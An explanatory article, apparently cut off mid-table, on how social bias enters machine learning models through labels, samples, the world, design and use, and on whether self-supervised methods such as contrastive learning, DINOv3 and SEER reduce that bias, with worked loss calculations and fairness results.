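# Whether self-supervised and reinforcement learning avoid the social bias found in labelled data

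## Labelled data and the ways social bias enters a model

Machine learning programs find patterns in data and use them to make predictions or decisions, instead of following rules written by a programmer. In supervised learning, the most familiar form, a person or institution attaches an answer, or label, to each training example, and the program learns to reproduce those answers. Two other forms can, in principle, do without such labels. In self-supervised learning, the answer comes from the data itself, such as the next word of a text. In reinforcement learning, the program acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat well-rewarded actions.

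Researchers have repeatedly found that supervised models treat social groups differently, for instance by making more errors on the faces of dark-skinned women. A common explanation is that people supplied the labels, so the model learned their prejudices. If that were the whole explanation, a model trained without labels would not have the problem. Whether it is depends on what labels do during training and what else can introduce bias.

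### How supervised learning works

In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) describe the machine learning process using the example of a lender that wants to predict who will repay a loan. The lender gathers records of past borrowers, each containing inputs, such as income, occupation and debt history, and a label showing whether the person repaid. Out of 1,000 records, the lender might use 600 to train the model, 100 to compare versions of it, and the remaining 300 for a final test on people whose records were not used in the earlier steps.

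Suppose a model predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan from a single input, her income, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It multiplies the income by a weight of 0.5, adds a constant of −1, and turns the result z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). A borrower with a scaled income of 0.8 gets z = −0.6, and so a predicted probability of repayment of 0.354. She did repay, so her label is 1. The usual measure of error in such a task, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, here about 1.04. Training shifts the weight and the constant in the direction that lowers the loss. One step of size 1 moves the weight to about 1.02 and the constant to about −0.35, which raises the borrower's predicted probability to 0.61 and lowers the loss to 0.49. Large models repeat the same step many times for every example, adjusting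 billions of weights.

Training generally means finding the function f that minimises the average of J(f(x), y), where x is the inputs, y is the label and J is the loss. This expression has no term for creditworthiness, illness or merit, so the model fits whatever y records.

Good labels are hard to get. Much of computer vision relied on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of face-analysis software, used three annotators and a board-certified dermatologist to label just 1,270 people by gender and skin type. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have. Developers therefore tend to use existing records, such as arrests, supervisors' ratings or medical bills. These are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the developers want to predict.

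### Two senses of social bias

Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or represents social groups, and it takes two forms. A performance gap is a difference in accuracy or error rate between groups, as when a speech recogniser makes more errors with one accent than another. A stereotyped association is a learned link between a group and an attribute, such as women and family. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022) tests image models for each form separately. One test counts how often a model attaches animal or crime labels to photographs of people of different genders, ages and skin tones. Another compares how well it recognises household objects in richer and poorer homes.

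A model can have one form of bias without the other. Suppose two models tag photographs of hospital staff as "doctor" or "nurse", and each is tested on 100 women doctors, 100 women nurses, 100 men doctors and 100 men nurses. Model A mislabels 20 women and 5 men in each job. Model B tags 20 of the women doctors as nurses and 20 of the men nurses as doctors, and makes no other mistakes.

| | Model A | Model B |
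|---|---|---|
| Women tagged wrongly (of 200) | 40 | 20 |
| Men tagged wrongly (of 200) | 10 | 20 |
| Women tagged "nurse" (truth: 100) | 100 | 120 |
| Men tagged "nurse" (truth: 100) | 100 | 80 |

Model A has a performance gap between the sexes but shows no stereotyping, because its mistakes about women go against the stereotype as often as they follow it. Model B has the same error rate for both sexes, but all its errors follow the stereotype, so an auditor who compared only error rates would miss this bias.

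Performance gaps are also hard to assess because errors can be counted in many ways. *Fairness in machine learning* (de Bodt, Mulders and colleagues, 2026) lists nineteen criteria. One family, called separation, requires true-positive and false-positive rates to be equal across groups. Another, called sufficiency, requires that among people with the same score, the same share in each group turn out to have the predicted outcome. Both compare the prediction with the label, so if the label is skewed, a model can satisfy either criterion and still treat a group badly.

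### Five routes

Suresh and Guttag use two invented cases to show the problem with the phrase "biased data". In the first, a medical researcher's model misses more heart attacks in women than in men because its training data includes too few women who had them. She adds more of these women's records and retrains the model, and it improves. In the second, her colleague has a model that predicts job candidates' suitability from their CVs and from ratings that people gave them, and it underrates women. He also adds data on more women, but the model doesn't improve, because the original ratings were unfair to women and the new ones from the same source are unfair in the same way.

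The seven sources of harm in their framework can be grouped into five routes by which bias enters:

- the labels, which may measure the wrong thing or measure it less accurately for some groups;
- the sample, which may contain too few people of some kind;
- the unequal world that the data records, however accurately;
- the objective and other design choices, which settle what counts as a good model;
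- the use that people make of the model once it exists.

Social bias often enters a model by several routes at once, and the same fact can fall under more than one of them. Distinguishing the routes is still useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

### A biased label: cost in place of need

The clearest evidence on labels comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, outputs and objective of a commercial program that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such programs to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile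 and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. They used each patient's total medical costs in the following year as the label and left race out of the inputs. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year. The program therefore predicted costs accurately but underestimated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the lower costs to barriers such as transport and work, to discrimination, and to lower trust in the health system.

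To measure the size of the problem, the researchers ran a simulation that did not involve training a new model. They swapped White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the health gap at the cut-off vanished. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. To test how much a better label would help, the researchers used the hospital's own data to train new models that differed only in their label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

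Only the label differed between these models, so the label caused the near doubling from 14.1% to 26.7%. Research on bias can rarely isolate a cause this way. A perfect label might have a larger effect, because a count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, and Suresh and Guttag point out that doctors miss some conditions more often in some groups. The program's manufacturer confirmed the finding in its own data on 3.7 million patients. A label combining health and cost then cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, at equal scores, by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

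The harm in this case came from using an accounting record as a label for something else. The record was accurate and cheap to collect, and no prejudiced annotator was involved.

### A skewed sample: faces

*Gender Shades* is the standard example for sampling. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for a range of skin colours and a high proportion of women in parliament. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through three commercial products that classify a face as male or female. The error rates, in per cent, were these:

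| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Overall accuracy was between 87.9% and 93.7%, and a customer could not have detected this disparity from those figures. The European portraits were generally better quality than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament has both lighter- and darker-skinned members and consistent photographs. The disparity was still present, with error rates between 23.8% and 36.0% for darker-skinned women.

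The usual explanation is that the three companies trained their products on too few dark-skinned women. This is probably right, but it is an inference, because none of them disclosed its training data. Buolamwini and Gebru could show directly that the field's test sets were skewed. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience, both public benchmarks. Darker-skinned women were 4.4% of IJB-A, so a product that failed on a third of them would have lost only about 1.5 points of accuracy on a test with that make-up. For ImageNet, the training sample is known. About 45% of its pictures come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a study in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did markedly worse on some categories, such as "bridegroom", in pictures from Pakistan and India.

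All three companies had released new versions by August 2018. Later audits found that the difference in error rates between the best- and worst-served groups had shrunk to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft and 3.6 for Face++, but was still 16.7 for IBM. Amazon's product, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women in the same month.

Gaps also persist in face search, a different task in which software looks for a suspect's photograph among millions. In December 2025 the British government published the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the Police National Database's face-search software. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that, at one of the less strict settings, the rate of false matches was 0.04% for White subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects.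 According to the AI Incident Database, the Home Office said it had since bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias. Results for live street cameras conflict. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* describes both that study and a National Physical Laboratory test of the same technology that found no statistically significant difference. So companies can narrow such gaps a great deal, sometimes within months, but a good result for one product or setting does not reliably predict the result for another.

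### The world, the design and the use

Even with perfect labels and a perfect sample, a model would learn the world as it is, including its social biases. An earlier version of Suresh and Guttag's framework, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), gives the example of an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women led 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. A search engine that showed 5% women would reflect that fact accurately but also reinforce a stereotype. Google chose to show a higher proportion of women. More data could not have settled what proportion to show, because the disagreement is about what the results ought to look like. Stereotyped associations mostly enter models through data that reflects the world as it is. Tests have found many of them in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that models learn from ordinary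 text and use to represent words.

Design choices can enlarge performance gaps that the data made possible. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022), which applies the same framework to software that identifies people by their voices, uses the term "learning bias" for modelling choices that amplify differences in performance. Averaging the error over all examples during training is one such choice. If a group supplies 5% of the examples, a rise in its error rate from 10% to 30% adds only one percentage point to the overall error. A developer who looks only at overall error would accept that rise in exchange for a two-point drop in everyone else's error rate. A single model can also fail when the same measurement means different things in different people. Levels of HbA1c, a blood marker used to diagnose diabetes, differ across ethnic groups and between the sexes in complicated ways,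 so one model may suit no group well, even if every group supplies the same number of examples.

Bias can also come from how people use a model. Courts have used scores built to predict reoffending to help decide the length of sentences. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British police forces successfully pressed to use a version of the database search known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate one yielded fewer potential suspects. Both versions used the same algorithm, and the harm depended on where people set the threshold. Human oversight does not reliably correct such bias. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors had a say in who joined the programme, yet 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from a random draw from the same risk bands.

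Using a model also affects the data it is later trained on. A lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid, so people like her are missing from the next round of training.

### What removing the labels leaves open

Training without labels removes one of the five routes by which bias enters a model. A model that learns to predict the next word of a text, for example, is not trained to treat medical costs as a measure of illness. The other four routes remain. Somebody still chose the text, and some people wrote far more of it than others. The text still describes an unequal world. The model still has an objective, though a different one, and people will still use the model for their own purposes. The question is whether these four routes carry less bias than before, as much, or more.

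Obermeyer and colleagues call labels "the key determinant of both predictive quality and predictive bias". Their experiments support this for the hospital program they studied. The claim is much less plausible for *Gender Shades*, where the label was "male" or "female" and wrong labels are unlikely to explain error rates of 34.7% in one group and 0.3% in another. The benefit of removing labels may well differ between applications.

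Training without labels is also a matter of degree. A self-supervised image model produces embeddings, and it cannot label an image "doctor" or "nurse" until someone attaches names to those embeddings. Goyal and colleagues had to fine-tune such models, or train them further, on labelled pictures before they could test whether the models assigned harmful labels. De Bodt and colleagues describe self-supervised training as a stage that usually comes before a supervised task. Human judgements enter chatbots again when developers train them on people's ratings of their answers. Checking any model for a performance gap also requires labels for the correct answers and usually for the groups being compared.

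## How self-supervised learning works and how it caught up with labels

Self-supervised learning keeps most of the training procedure described above but takes the correct answers from the data itself. A developer hides or alters part of the data, and the model learns to recover the original. Developers usually want the knowledge of language or images that the model gains this way, rather than the recovered data. They use that knowledge later, often after fine-tuning the model, so they call this first stage pretraining.

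### Predicting words

Chatbots start out as models that predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", "like" a probability of 0.2 after "I really", and "chocolate" a probability of 0.01 after "I really like" (the numbers are invented). The negative natural logarithms are 3.00, 1.61 and 4.61. Their average, 3.07, is the loss. For a text with T predicted tokens, the formula is:

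L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

This is the same cross-entropy loss used for the lender's model, but with tens of thousands of possible answers instead of two. Researchers also report the perplexity, e^L, which is 21.5 here. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 21.5 equally likely words.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes the same process as training a compressor. A token with probability p takes up about −log₂ p bits in a compressed file, so a token with a probability of 0.5 takes up 1 bit and one with a probability of 0.01 takes up 6.6. Any regularity the model learns from the text, whether in grammar, facts or habits of speech about men and women, makes the file shorter and the loss lower. If 80% of the sentences that begin "The nurse said that" continue with "she" and the rest with "he", the average loss at that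 word is lowest, at 0.50 nats, when the model gives "she" a probability of 0.8 and "he" 0.2. A model that gave both pronouns 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69 nats.

A variant hides words in the middle of a text. BERT, which Google released in 2018, trained on passages with about 15% of the tokens hidden and predicted them from the words on both sides. The loss is the same but is computed only at the hidden positions. Seeing both sides helps with tasks such as matching a search query to a page. A model trained on next-word prediction can also write, one token at a time, and next-word prediction became the standard method for large language models.

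### Puzzles made from pictures

Computer vision had more trouble than language in finding a good training task. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, say this is because a language has a finite list of tokens, and a model can give each of them a probability, whereas the brightness and colour of a missing image patch can vary continuously.

Early researchers invented puzzles for networks to solve. In the rotation task, a program turns each picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network has to predict the rotation. In the jigsaw task, the program cuts the picture into tiles and shuffles them, and the network has to predict the original arrangement. Other puzzles involved colouring black-and-white photographs or filling in holes. A network might learn about legs and heads to tell that a dog is upside down, but it can often solve the puzzle just by finding the sky, which does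 not necessarily help it tell a dog from a wolf.

Another approach lets the network produce its own categories. The network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers, and a program groups similar embeddings into clusters. Each picture's cluster number then serves as its label in the next round of training. *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning visual models* (Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo, 2022) explains that the first version was unstable because the numbering of the clusters changed at every round. Later versions updated the clusters gradually, along with the network.

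### Contrastive learning, worked by hand

Contrastive learning drops the puzzle. A program makes two altered versions of each picture, for example by cropping it in two places and changing the colours. Training pulls the embeddings of these two versions together and pushes the embeddings of other pictures away. For one version of a picture, the usual loss is:

L = −ln [ e^(s₊/τ) / Σ e^(s/τ) ]

Here s is the similarity between two embeddings (the cosine of the angle between them, at most 1), s₊ is the similarity to the other version of the same picture, and the sum runs over that version and all the other pictures. The developer sets the temperature τ, and a low value makes the loss concentrate on the most similar pictures.

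Take three photographs: a brown dog, a black dog and a bus. The program makes two crops of the brown dog and compares the first crop with the second and with the other two photographs. With invented similarities and a temperature of 0.5, the calculation looks like this:

| Compared with the first crop of the brown dog | Similarity s | e^(s/0.5) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second crop of the brown dog | 0.8 | 4.95 | 0.52 |
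| Black dog | 0.6 | 3.32 | 0.35 |
| Bus | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.13 |

The loss is −ln 0.52, or 0.65. Training pushes each wrong picture away in proportion to its share, so it pushes the black dog 2.7 times as hard as the bus. If the similarities then change to 0.9, 0.4 and 0.0, the share of the correct crop rises to 0.65 and the loss falls to 0.43.

The black dog gets the stronger push even though it is also a dog, because the formula does not include the kind of object in a picture. Dogs still end up near each other because the network has to separate millions of pictures using a limited list of numbers, and pictures with a lot in common stay closer than pictures with little in common (0.4 against 0.0 in the example). The shared features can be anything visible, including the background, the clothes and the setting.

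The method works better with many pictures to push away. SimCLR takes them from the same batch, so it uses large batches, which Sirotkin and colleagues list as 4,096 pictures. MoCo can use smaller batches of 256 because it keeps a store of embeddings from earlier batches.

### Collapse and how to prevent it

Without the black dog and the bus, the only remaining goal is to give the two crops of the brown dog similar embeddings. The easiest way to do that is to give every picture the same embedding, which researchers call collapse. The network then gets a perfect score, but its embeddings are useless. The contrastive loss penalizes collapse because all three similarities would be 1, each share would be a third, and the loss would rise to ln 3, or 1.10.

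Collapse is a danger only when the network produces its own targets. When a network predicts the next word, predicts an image's rotation or solves a jigsaw, the data determines the correct answer. A network that gave the same output for every picture would get the rotation right only a quarter of the time, and training would soon move it away from that.

BYOL, a method from 2020, learns without comparing different pictures. It uses two copies of a network. The first, with a small extra network attached, learns to predict the embedding that the second gives to another version of the same picture. Training adjusts only the first copy directly, and the second copy's weights move slowly towards the first's. Each weight becomes, say, 99% of its old value plus 1% of the first copy's value, so a weight of 0.500 moves to 0.501 if the first copy has 0.600. The network could still get a perfect score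 by collapsing, which means giving every picture the same embedding. In practice, this does not happen as long as the extra network is present and the second copy receives no direct correction.

DINO works in a similar way, with a "student" that learns and a "teacher" whose weights are a moving average of the student's. Both sort each picture into a large number of nameless categories and give each category a probability. The student receives small crops as well as large ones, the teacher only large ones, and the student's loss is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities:

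L = −Σ p_teacher(k) × ln p_student(k)

A student network given only the dog's ear must therefore match the output of a teacher network given most of the dog. The networks could collapse by putting every picture in the same category or by spreading every picture evenly over all categories. The original DINO subtracted a running average from the teacher's outputs to prevent the first and sharpened the teacher's probabilities to prevent the second. The latest version, DINOv3, replaces the running average with a procedure that balances each batch across the categories, and adds a small penalty when embeddings in a batch are too close together.

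Masking also works for images. A masked autoencoder cuts a picture into square patches, hides most of them and predicts the missing pixels. Collapse isn't a risk because the pixels are fixed, but the network also has to predict fine details such as the exact texture of grass. Yann LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), proposed in 2022, predicts the embedding of the hidden part instead of its pixels. According to Siméoni and colleagues, this produces more powerful and higher-level features, and researchers have since extended the method to video. Collapse becomes a risk again because the network now produces the targets. JEPA models guard against it with a slowly updated second network, much as BYOL does, or by penalising embeddings that vary too little between pictures.

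### Closing the gap on ImageNet

The standard test for these methods uses ImageNet. After pretraining, researchers freeze the network and train a simple classifier on its embeddings, using ImageNet's labels. High accuracy means that the embeddings already separate the 1,000 categories well. Sirotkin and colleagues collected results for eleven self-supervised methods and one supervised model, all using the same network design, ResNet-50, and the same training pictures. These are nine of the twelve:

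| Training | Passes through the data | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 105 | 48.6 |
| Rotation | 70 | 55.0 |
| Clustering (ODC) | 440 | 57.7 |
| MoCo | 200 | 61.0 |
| SimCLR | 200 | 66.6 |
| MoCo v2 | 200 | 67.7 |
| BYOL | 200 | 71.6 |
| SwAV | 200 | 73.9 |
| With labels | 90 | 74.1 |

Self-supervised methods trailed supervised training by 25.6 percentage points in 2016, with the jigsaw method, and by 0.3 in 2020, with SwAV, which combines clustering with contrastive learning. Supervised training was still more efficient, needing fewer than half as many passes through the data as SwAV. ImageNet results also make self-supervision look slightly better than it is, because people chose the dataset's categories and searched for pictures to fit them, and that selection remains when the labels are removed.

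Pretraining without labels had the potential to do more than match training with labels on ImageNet, because it could use pictures that nobody had sorted. Larger networks need more data than ImageNet offers. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026), a study of DINO-style training, trained DINOv2 networks of different sizes on ImageNet alone. The largest did no better than a much smaller one at matching parts of objects across pictures (47.2% against 47.3%), even after three times as many training steps.

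By then captions had replaced ImageNet's labels as the main rival. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, applies the contrastive loss to pairs of pictures and texts from the internet, pulling each picture towards its own caption and pushing it away from others. Researchers call this weak supervision. People didn't write the captions to train a model, but they did choose what to mention. DINOv2, a model with 1.1 billion weights that Meta trained on 142 million pictures without captions, was the first self-supervised model to match or beat open versions of CLIP on a range of tasks.

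DINOv3, released in August 2025, has 6.7 billion weights. Meta drew its data from about 17 billion public Instagram pictures, of which an automatic procedure kept 1.689 billion. Its loss combines DINO's matching of crops with the prediction of embeddings for hidden patches. At this size a new form of collapse appeared. After about 200,000 training steps, the network kept getting better at classifying whole pictures but worse at outlining the objects in them, because the embeddings of different patches in the same picture were becoming too similar. Siméoni and colleagues corrected this with a method they call Gram anchoring. They compute the similarity between every pair of patches in a picture and compare the resulting table with the one from an earlier stage of training, when the patches were still distinct:

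L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

X_S holds the current network's patch embeddings, and X_G holds those of the earlier network. The embeddings can keep changing as long as the pattern of similarities between them stays close to the earlier pattern. The researchers introduced the new loss only after a million steps, but outlining still improved markedly within the next 10,000.

On tasks that need an answer for every part of a picture, such as outlining objects or estimating depth, DINOv3 clearly beat models trained with captions. It was about level with them on classifying whole pictures, although the largest caption-trained model had processed 86 billion picture-text pairs. *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026), which describes an entry in a robotics competition, offers some outside support. It compares models that divide outdoor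 scenes into labelled regions. A version of DINOv3 with 840 million weights scored 74.68%, against 66.05% for a supervised model with 3 billion. The two models also differ in design and pretraining data, so not all of the 8.6-point gap can be attributed to the absence of labels.

No model had clearly replaced DINOv3 by late 2026. *UltraBench 2* (September 2026), a test of image models on ultrasound scans, still used it as a strong general baseline. The newer method *CODI* (October 2026) reached 84.3% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, versus 83.6% for the original DINO at a similar size. Its larger version scored 66.0 on following an object's outline through a video, above DINOv2's 64.2 but below the full DINOv3's 71.1.

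A model that has never seen text cannot find a picture from a written description, so Meta had to align DINOv3 with text in a separate step. Developers who need that ability from the start still train on captions. Csákány (2026) did this in *Clipstral* for a model that searches pictures and videos in many languages.

### How pretraining replaced labelled sets for text

Until about 2018, a researcher who wanted a program to answer questions or judge film reviews collected a labelled set for that task and trained a model on it. OpenAI's first GPT model, released that year, learned to predict the next word in text from more than 7,000 unpublished books. OpenAI then fine-tuned it on each task, and it beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 tests. The labelled sets were still necessary, but the model did most of its learning from unlabelled text.

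In 2020, GPT-3 made even fine-tuning optional. A user could put a few solved examples into the prompt, and the model would continue the pattern without changing its weights. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, while a BERT model fine-tuned on the full labelled sets scored 69.0. The best fine-tuned model scored 89.0, so labels still gave the best results on a given task. But one pretrained model could now do passably at many tasks it had not been trained for, and developers turned to making such models larger.

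After pretraining, today's chatbots go through further training, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on written examples. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model its knowledge, and the later stages let it use that knowledge.

### Pretraining in late 2026

Companies had stopped publishing much about pretraining, and from outside, progress seemed to have stalled. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI released the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Because the loss is a logarithm, the faster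 rate means that the typical probability a model gives to the correct token rises by 17% a year, compared with 2% before.

It is disputed how much of the jump reflects a lasting change. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up and may not continue. The measurement is also in doubt because the sample is small and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss without any change in ability.

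The improvement is real and not confined to OpenAI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. That omission matters because reinforcement learning produced much of the capability difference between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which scored 127 and 149 despite having roughly the same pretraining loss (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Self-supervised pretraining is still improving and still supplies the foundation, but it no longer accounts for everything a finished model can do. Because the test sample is computer code, the curve does not show how the models treat social groups.

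### What people still decide

Self-supervised training needs no labels, but people still have to make many decisions about it. They choose the training task, which Sirotkin and colleagues found affects how many stereotyped associations a network picks up. They also choose how to alter the pictures. Contrastive learning and DINO treat two versions of a photograph as the same thing, so the alterations define which differences the network should ignore. Random changes of colour teach it that a red car and a blue car are alike, but would be a poor choice for a model that has to tell ripe fruit from unripe.

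For text, the most consequential choices concern the data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. The newest data cut the computation needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12.0, while the newest recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The models were tiny by the standards of 2026, so the ratio may not hold for the largest ones. The data gains came from broader collection and from better ways to extract, select and filter text. People design these filters, and if they judge a filter by benchmark scores, they may not notice whose writing it removes.

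Image models depend on selection just as much. Meta's earlier SEER model had trained on raw Instagram pictures. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues tested what selection adds by training on each kind of data for 200,000 steps:

| Test (accuracy or score, %) | Raw pictures | Curated mixture |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, simple classifier | 84.8 | 87.2 |
| ObjectNet (everyday objects in unusual positions) | 70.3 | 72.8 |
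| iNaturalist (animal and plant species) | 70.1 | 87.0 |
| Finding pictures of the same Paris landmark | 63.3 | 85.9 |

The gains are small for everyday objects and large for species and landmarks, which make up a small part of what people post on Instagram. The curated mixture has three parts. For the first, a program used embeddings from an earlier model, DINOv2, to group the pictures into clusters at five levels, from 200 million small clusters to 25,000 large ones. It then drew from the clusters evenly so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones. What counts as a separate subject therefore depends on DINOv2's embeddings. For the second part, the program searched for Instagram pictures that resembled those in existing research collections. The third part consists of public research collections, including ImageNet. One training step in ten used only ImageNet pictures. DINOv3 never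 received their labels, but people had picked those pictures to fit a list of categories that other people had drawn up.

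## The view that self-supervision makes models fairer

People still make all these choices in self-supervised training, but nobody has to sort the examples into categories. Some researchers therefore expect fairer models, and they give one argument about labels and another about data.

Labels determine which differences a network learns to detect. A network trained on ImageNet's labels must put every picture into one of 1,000 categories, and its training does not reward detecting differences between people, homes or countries that leave the category unchanged. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (Goyal, Duval and colleagues, 2022) calls this a "narrow output space". A self-supervised network has to tell pictures apart using any differences it can detect, so it may learn about whatever varies in its data. Labels may also carry prejudice. *Using Self-supervised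 Learning Can Improve Model Fairness* (Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues, 2024) argues that such prejudice does less harm after self-supervised pretraining, because the labels are used only during fine-tuning, when the network's embeddings have largely formed.

The argument about data is that labelling is expensive, which keeps labelled collections small and tends to limit them to a few countries. Unlabelled pictures cost very little, so a developer can take them from far more people and places. ImageNet classifiers have trouble recognising South Asian bridegrooms, but Meta's self-supervised model SEER gave pictures hashtagged "shaadi" (an Indian wedding) embeddings close to those of pictures tagged "bridesmaid".

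The argument about labels implies that removing them makes a model fairer even if the data stays the same. The argument about data implies only that doing without labels lets developers collect better data, which makes the model fairer. If a study changes both the labels and the data, its results cannot be used to distinguish between these two explanations.

### SEER and a billion Instagram pictures

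SEER is the best-known evidence for this view. Goyal, Duval and colleagues used SwAV to train networks of up to 10 billion weights on one billion public Instagram pictures, drawn at random without filtering or balancing. They left out pictures from the European Union to comply with its privacy law. A sample of 10 million pictures included pictures from 192 countries. American pictures were still heavily represented. The researchers assigned about half of 30,000 common hashtags to the United States. The training data also leave out everyone who does not post publicly on Instagram.

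One of the fairness tests uses the embeddings directly. For each of 2,982 photographs of faces, a program searches a collection of 24,108 other faces for the one with the most similar embedding. The table gives the percentage of searches in which the two people have the same gender.

| Model | Training pictures | Women | Men | Gap (points) | Darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | ImageNet | 67.5 | 91.8 | 24 | 58.2 |
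| SwAV | ImageNet | 62.1 | 93.0 | 31 | 50.3 |
| SEER, same network design | Instagram | 86.7 | 96.1 | 9 | 78.2 |
| SEER, 10 billion weights | Instagram | 93.9 | 95.8 | 2 | 90.3 |

SEER closed most of the gap by doing better on women, while the score for men rose slightly. But the smaller SEER trained on almost 800 times as many pictures as the supervised model, as well as without labels. The SwAV model in the second row is a control, because it learned from ImageNet's pictures without their labels. Its gap was wider than the supervised model's, and for darker-skinned women it did little better than picking a face at random. Using the same method on Instagram pictures reduced the gap from 31 points to 9. The improvement up to that point therefore came from the data, and the rest came from the larger network.

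In the companion study, Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues designed the tests and looked at the ten and fifty most similar faces instead of just one. By that measure, SwAV did slightly better than the supervised model, with a gap of 20 points against 25. So removing ImageNet's labels had a modest effect, and its direction depended on the measure. The amount of data mattered more. One million Instagram pictures gave about the same precision as ImageNet, 32 million gave much better results, and a billion added little.

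The companion study also tested a model trained to predict hashtags on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. Its gap was 11 points, less than half that of the supervised ImageNet model. Hashtags are labels, though people attach them for their own reasons and developers get them for free. Labelled data can therefore also provide most of the benefit of scale, as long as the labels are cheap. SEER did better still with less than a third as many pictures, but the hashtag model's pictures had been filtered, so the absence of labels may not be the reason.

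A network that ignored gender would have no gap on this test, because it would find a match about half the time for both women and men. SEER achieved its small gap by distinguishing women from men almost every time. This smaller gap in performance does not show whether the network links women or men with particular jobs or traits.

### Naming faces and household objects

The other two tests required labels, so Goyal, Duval and colleagues first fine-tuned every model on labelled pictures from a larger version of ImageNet. These tests therefore compare models that had all learned from labels.

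For the first of them, the researchers gave the models the same photographs of faces and counted how often each model labelled a photograph with an animal name, such as "ape" or "snake", or with a correct label, such as "face" or "people". The figures are percentages of photographs.

| | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
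| Animal label, supervised | 2.3 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Animal label, SwAV on ImageNet | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Animal label, largest SEER | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Human label, supervised | 37.4 | 18.5 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| Human label, SwAV on ImageNet | 58.7 | 58.2 | 32.2 | 43.1 |
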